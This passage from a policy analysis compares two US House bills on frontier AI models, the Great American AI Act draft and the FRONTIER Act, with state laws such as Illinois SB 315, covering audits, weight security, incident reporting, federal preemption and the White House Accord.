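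A developer could also argue that disclosure rules violate the First Amendment by forcing it to speak. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the amendment by making social media companies report how they define hate speech and similar content. The state laws on frontier models may be easier to defend, because whether a developer tested its model before release is a more factual matter. The federal government has joined xAI's case against Colorado, but the Colorado law imposed a duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination, which none of the three frontier model laws does.

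The administration has also started some oversight of its own. Shortly before the first House proposal came out, Trump signed an order to establish voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, Roll Call (2026) reported. By September, the administration faced criticism for keeping the details private, according to MLex (2026).

### Two proposals from the same sponsors

On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It covers jobs, research and cybersecurity as well as frontier models. IAPP's *A View from DC* notes that the draft appeared soon after the Illinois legislature passed SB 315 and greatly expands that bill's audit requirement.

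On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, a separate bill that deals only with frontier models. It grew out of the draft, according to the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). In effect, the bill rewrites one part of the draft, keeping many of the definitions and duties but changing who needs an audit and which state laws it would block.

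The table compares the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* with the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), both from the U.S. House of Representatives.

| | Great American AI Act (draft) | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs an audit | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue in the previous year | Frontier developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
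| Audit duty | Compliance and adequacy of safeguards, every six months | Compliance with the developer's framework, every year; the largest developers also need an assessment of adequacy at least every six months |
| Licensing of auditors | All auditors need a federal licence | Only those who assess adequacy need one |
| Weight security | The framework must cover it | The framework must cover it, and federal rules must set minimum requirements for frameworks |
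| Deadline for reporting a theft of weights | 15 days, even if nobody is hurt | 72 hours, even if nobody is hurt |
| State laws blocked | Laws specifically regulating the development of AI models | New obligations on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports |
| Length of preemption | Three years | No end date |
| Status | Released for comment | Introduced; had not advanced by 10 September 2026 |

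The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The GAAIA discussion draft had also met opposition, and ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reported that many observers thought it unlikely to pass the House.

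### How the federal audits would work

The FRONTIER Act's yearly audit requirement copies much of the Illinois clause, including the seven-part report and the test of substantial compliance. The developer would still choose and pay the auditor. But the auditor would have a right of access to "personnel" and "systems", so a developer could not simply refuse interviews, as it might in Illinois.

The penalties could also be much higher. Both proposals allow up to $1 million per violation and count each day as a separate violation. A developer that went 100 days without hiring a required auditor would risk up to $100 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

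The bill is weaker in other respects. Its yearly audit covers only the developer's framework, while the Illinois audit also covers transparency reports and misleading statements. Its bans on false statements apply only to particular documents, such as transparency reports and disclosure statements, so an executive could mislead a journalist about safety tests without violating the bans. It also lacks the draft's protections for whistleblowers.

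The different thresholds would change who needs an audit. Suppose Alder, the fictional developer from earlier examples, had $1 billion in revenue last year but spent only $800 million on AI over three years. It would need an audit under Illinois law but not under the FRONTIER Act. A start-up with $60 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending over the same periods would need only the federal audit.

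The bill would require more of the largest developers than a check on whether they keep their promises. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a federally licensed IVO. The IVO would judge whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk.

That question is hard to answer. If a model had a one in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, the expected loss would be $1 billion, and the model might pass if its expected benefits were worth $5 billion. But nobody can estimate such a chance reliably, and the people harmed might not be those who benefited. Cotra's objection that the field has no settled methods for measuring some of these risks applies much more strongly to this question than to the Illinois audit.

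A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license IVOs. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence of an IVO that approved inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This would give an IVO a reason to be strict even though its client could replace it. However, the bill would protect licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes, except where their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. That would make insurance easier for IVOs to get but remove another reason for them to be careful.

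An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development or use for up to 45 days, and then for renewable 90-day periods.

### A federal minimum for weight security

The state laws require a framework to cover the security of "unreleased" weights, which leaves it unclear whether they include the weights of a model that customers use through a website. Both proposals would settle this by using "nonpublic" instead, which would clearly include those weights as long as the developer kept them secret.

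Only the FRONTIER Act requires federal officials to issue minimum requirements for every subject in a framework, including weight security. Officials could require protection at RAND's SL3, which should stop insiders and crime syndicates, or only require every framework to name the person in charge of security. The draft would allow but not require officials to write rules on how developers manage risk, and would order a study of whether existing protections for weights are sufficient, according to the Office of Representative Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*.

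Both would also close the gap in incident reporting. In the earlier example, Alder discovered at 9 am on 6 March 2028 that a contractor had stolen its weights. No state law required a report, because nobody had been hurt. Alder would have to report the theft by 9 am on 9 March under the FRONTIER Act, or by 21 March under the draft.

### What would remain of the state laws?

The draft would probably block most of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 for three years. The Future of Privacy Forum expects it to affect these three laws most, but notes that the line between developing a model and deploying it can be hard to draw. A chatbot law that required changes to a model's training before release might count as regulating either one. Unless Congress renewed the preemption and the federal audits, both would end at the same time, and the states could enforce their own laws again.

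The FRONTIER Act covers fewer subjects but has no end date. Its ban on "new substantive obligations" is ambiguous. Illinois could argue that its audit requirement is not new if it was already law when Congress acted. A developer could reply that "new" means anything beyond the federal rules. The developer's reading better fits the sponsors' aim of a single national standard, and a court would probably prefer it.

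Several kinds of state rule might survive the FRONTIER Act:

- California's compulsory register of AI auditors, because it puts obligations on auditors and not on developers
- audits that a state requires from companies selling AI to its own agencies, because the bill protects state rules on procurement
- the limit on research computing in California's SB 27, because the limit itself is not a disclosure, audit or reporting rule
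- a direct duty to protect model weights, like the one in SB 1047, for the same reason

The last two are the least certain. A developer could argue that detailed federal rules leave no room for state ones, even on subjects the bill does not list. The draft would more clearly block both, since they regulate how companies develop models.

The bill could also create a gap between the end of state enforcement and the start of federal duties. If it became law on 1 March 2027, California could lose the power to enforce most of SB 53 that day, but developers would have until 1 March 2028 to publish a federal framework and hire an auditor. The Illinois audit duty, which is due to begin on 1 January 2028, might never take effect. Congress could avoid the gap by delaying preemption until the federal duties begin.

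### When Illinois would accept a federal standard

Section 17 of SB 315 deals with federal rules that exist alongside the Illinois act. It tells the state's emergency management agency to designate federal laws, regulations or guidance documents that a developer may follow instead. Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, a federal standard must:

- have incident reporting rules that are substantially equivalent to those in Illinois, or stricter, although the reports need not go to Illinois
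- aim to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk in substantially equivalent ways
- require independent audits of a developer's risk assessments and incident reporting, under requirements that are substantially equivalent or stricter

A developer must declare to the agency that it is using this option. Illinois will then treat it as complying with the state act to the extent that it meets the federal standard. If it breaks the federal standard, it also violates the Illinois act. Alder could therefore use one audit to meet both governments' requirements, but it could not avoid an audit by choosing a federal standard that doesn't require one.

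Section 17 would not protect the Illinois audit from preemption, because a state cannot set conditions on when federal law overrides its own. Section 17 would matter if Congress passed federal requirements but left state law in place.

In that case, each House proposal might fail one of the tests. The draft allows 15 days to report an incident, while Illinois allows 72 hours. The FRONTIER Act matches the Illinois deadline, but its yearly audit covers the developer's framework and does not clearly cover incident reporting. The agency might still accept it, since the Illinois audit does not cover incident reporting either.

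### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies will have to choose auditors before they know the standards.

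The accord could bring in outside auditors a year before Illinois requires them. Audit firms would gain practice, and a developer could later hire the same firm for its Illinois audit if the firm met the state's competence and independence rules. But the accord binds only the companies that agreed to it, while SB 315 applies to every developer above its thresholds.

The larger difference is enforcement. A company that hires no auditor by the end of 2026 may displease the president, but it will not owe a penalty for breaking a voluntary promise, as it could for missing an audit under Illinois law. State law could still apply if a company lied about keeping its commitment. For example, a developer that falsely claimed an outside auditor had checked its safeguards could violate SB 53's ban on misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk.

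The accord probably does not qualify under Section 17, because a voluntary commitment does not "require" an audit. Federal guidance could qualify if it made equivalent audits a condition of meeting its standard, but it would also need suitable rules on incident reporting.

### The case for one national rule

Obernolte and Trahan argue that a single standard would protect the public and give developers clear rules. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists greater uniformity among the main reasons for their draft. OpenAI also prefers federal requirements. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote in a blog post quoted by MLex that federal policymakers could set consistent rules on assessors' qualifications, security and access to sensitive information. Newsom has also urged Congress to act, though he continues to sign state laws. BSA, a trade association for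 software companies, warns that separate state standards would add fragmentation.

The shortage of auditors makes this case stronger. If five states each required a separate audit, the earlier estimate of 1,320 person-weeks a year would rise to 6,600. Each audit team would also learn where a developer's security was weakest. The burden would be smaller if states accepted the same audit report, which they could do without a federal law.

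### The case for state action

Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said the draft Great American AI Act "does not justify preempting states' ability to pass their own AI safeguards", according to Your AI Reference's *Congress Unveils 269-Page Great American AI Act Proposing Federal Preemption* (2026). McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) reported that the House Democratic Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy also criticised the draft. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex that states would keep acting if Congress did not, and predicted that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

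States have also moved faster than Congress and learned from one another. Illinois added an audit to California's text, and New York's bill would correct several weaknesses in the Illinois version. Permanent preemption would stop most of this experimentation before anyone had seen the first Illinois reports.

The FRONTIER Act would make some mistakes hard to correct. It lets the Under Secretary raise the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending but not lower them. If models trained with 10^25 operations became dangerous, only Congress could extend the federal duties to them. The bill would also stop states from requiring audits of those models, because its preemption clause covers all AI developers, not just frontier developers.

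States would keep some role in enforcement. Their attorneys general could choose to receive federal reports and sue developers for federal penalties, which would help if federal officials were slow to act. But the attorneys general could not raise a minimum that federal officials had set too low.

Congress could instead set a national minimum and let states add to it, as federal health privacy law generally does. Federal licensing could determine who is qualified to audit, and developers could use one audit report for every state. States could address risks that Congress had missed, but developers would still have to follow more than one set of rules.
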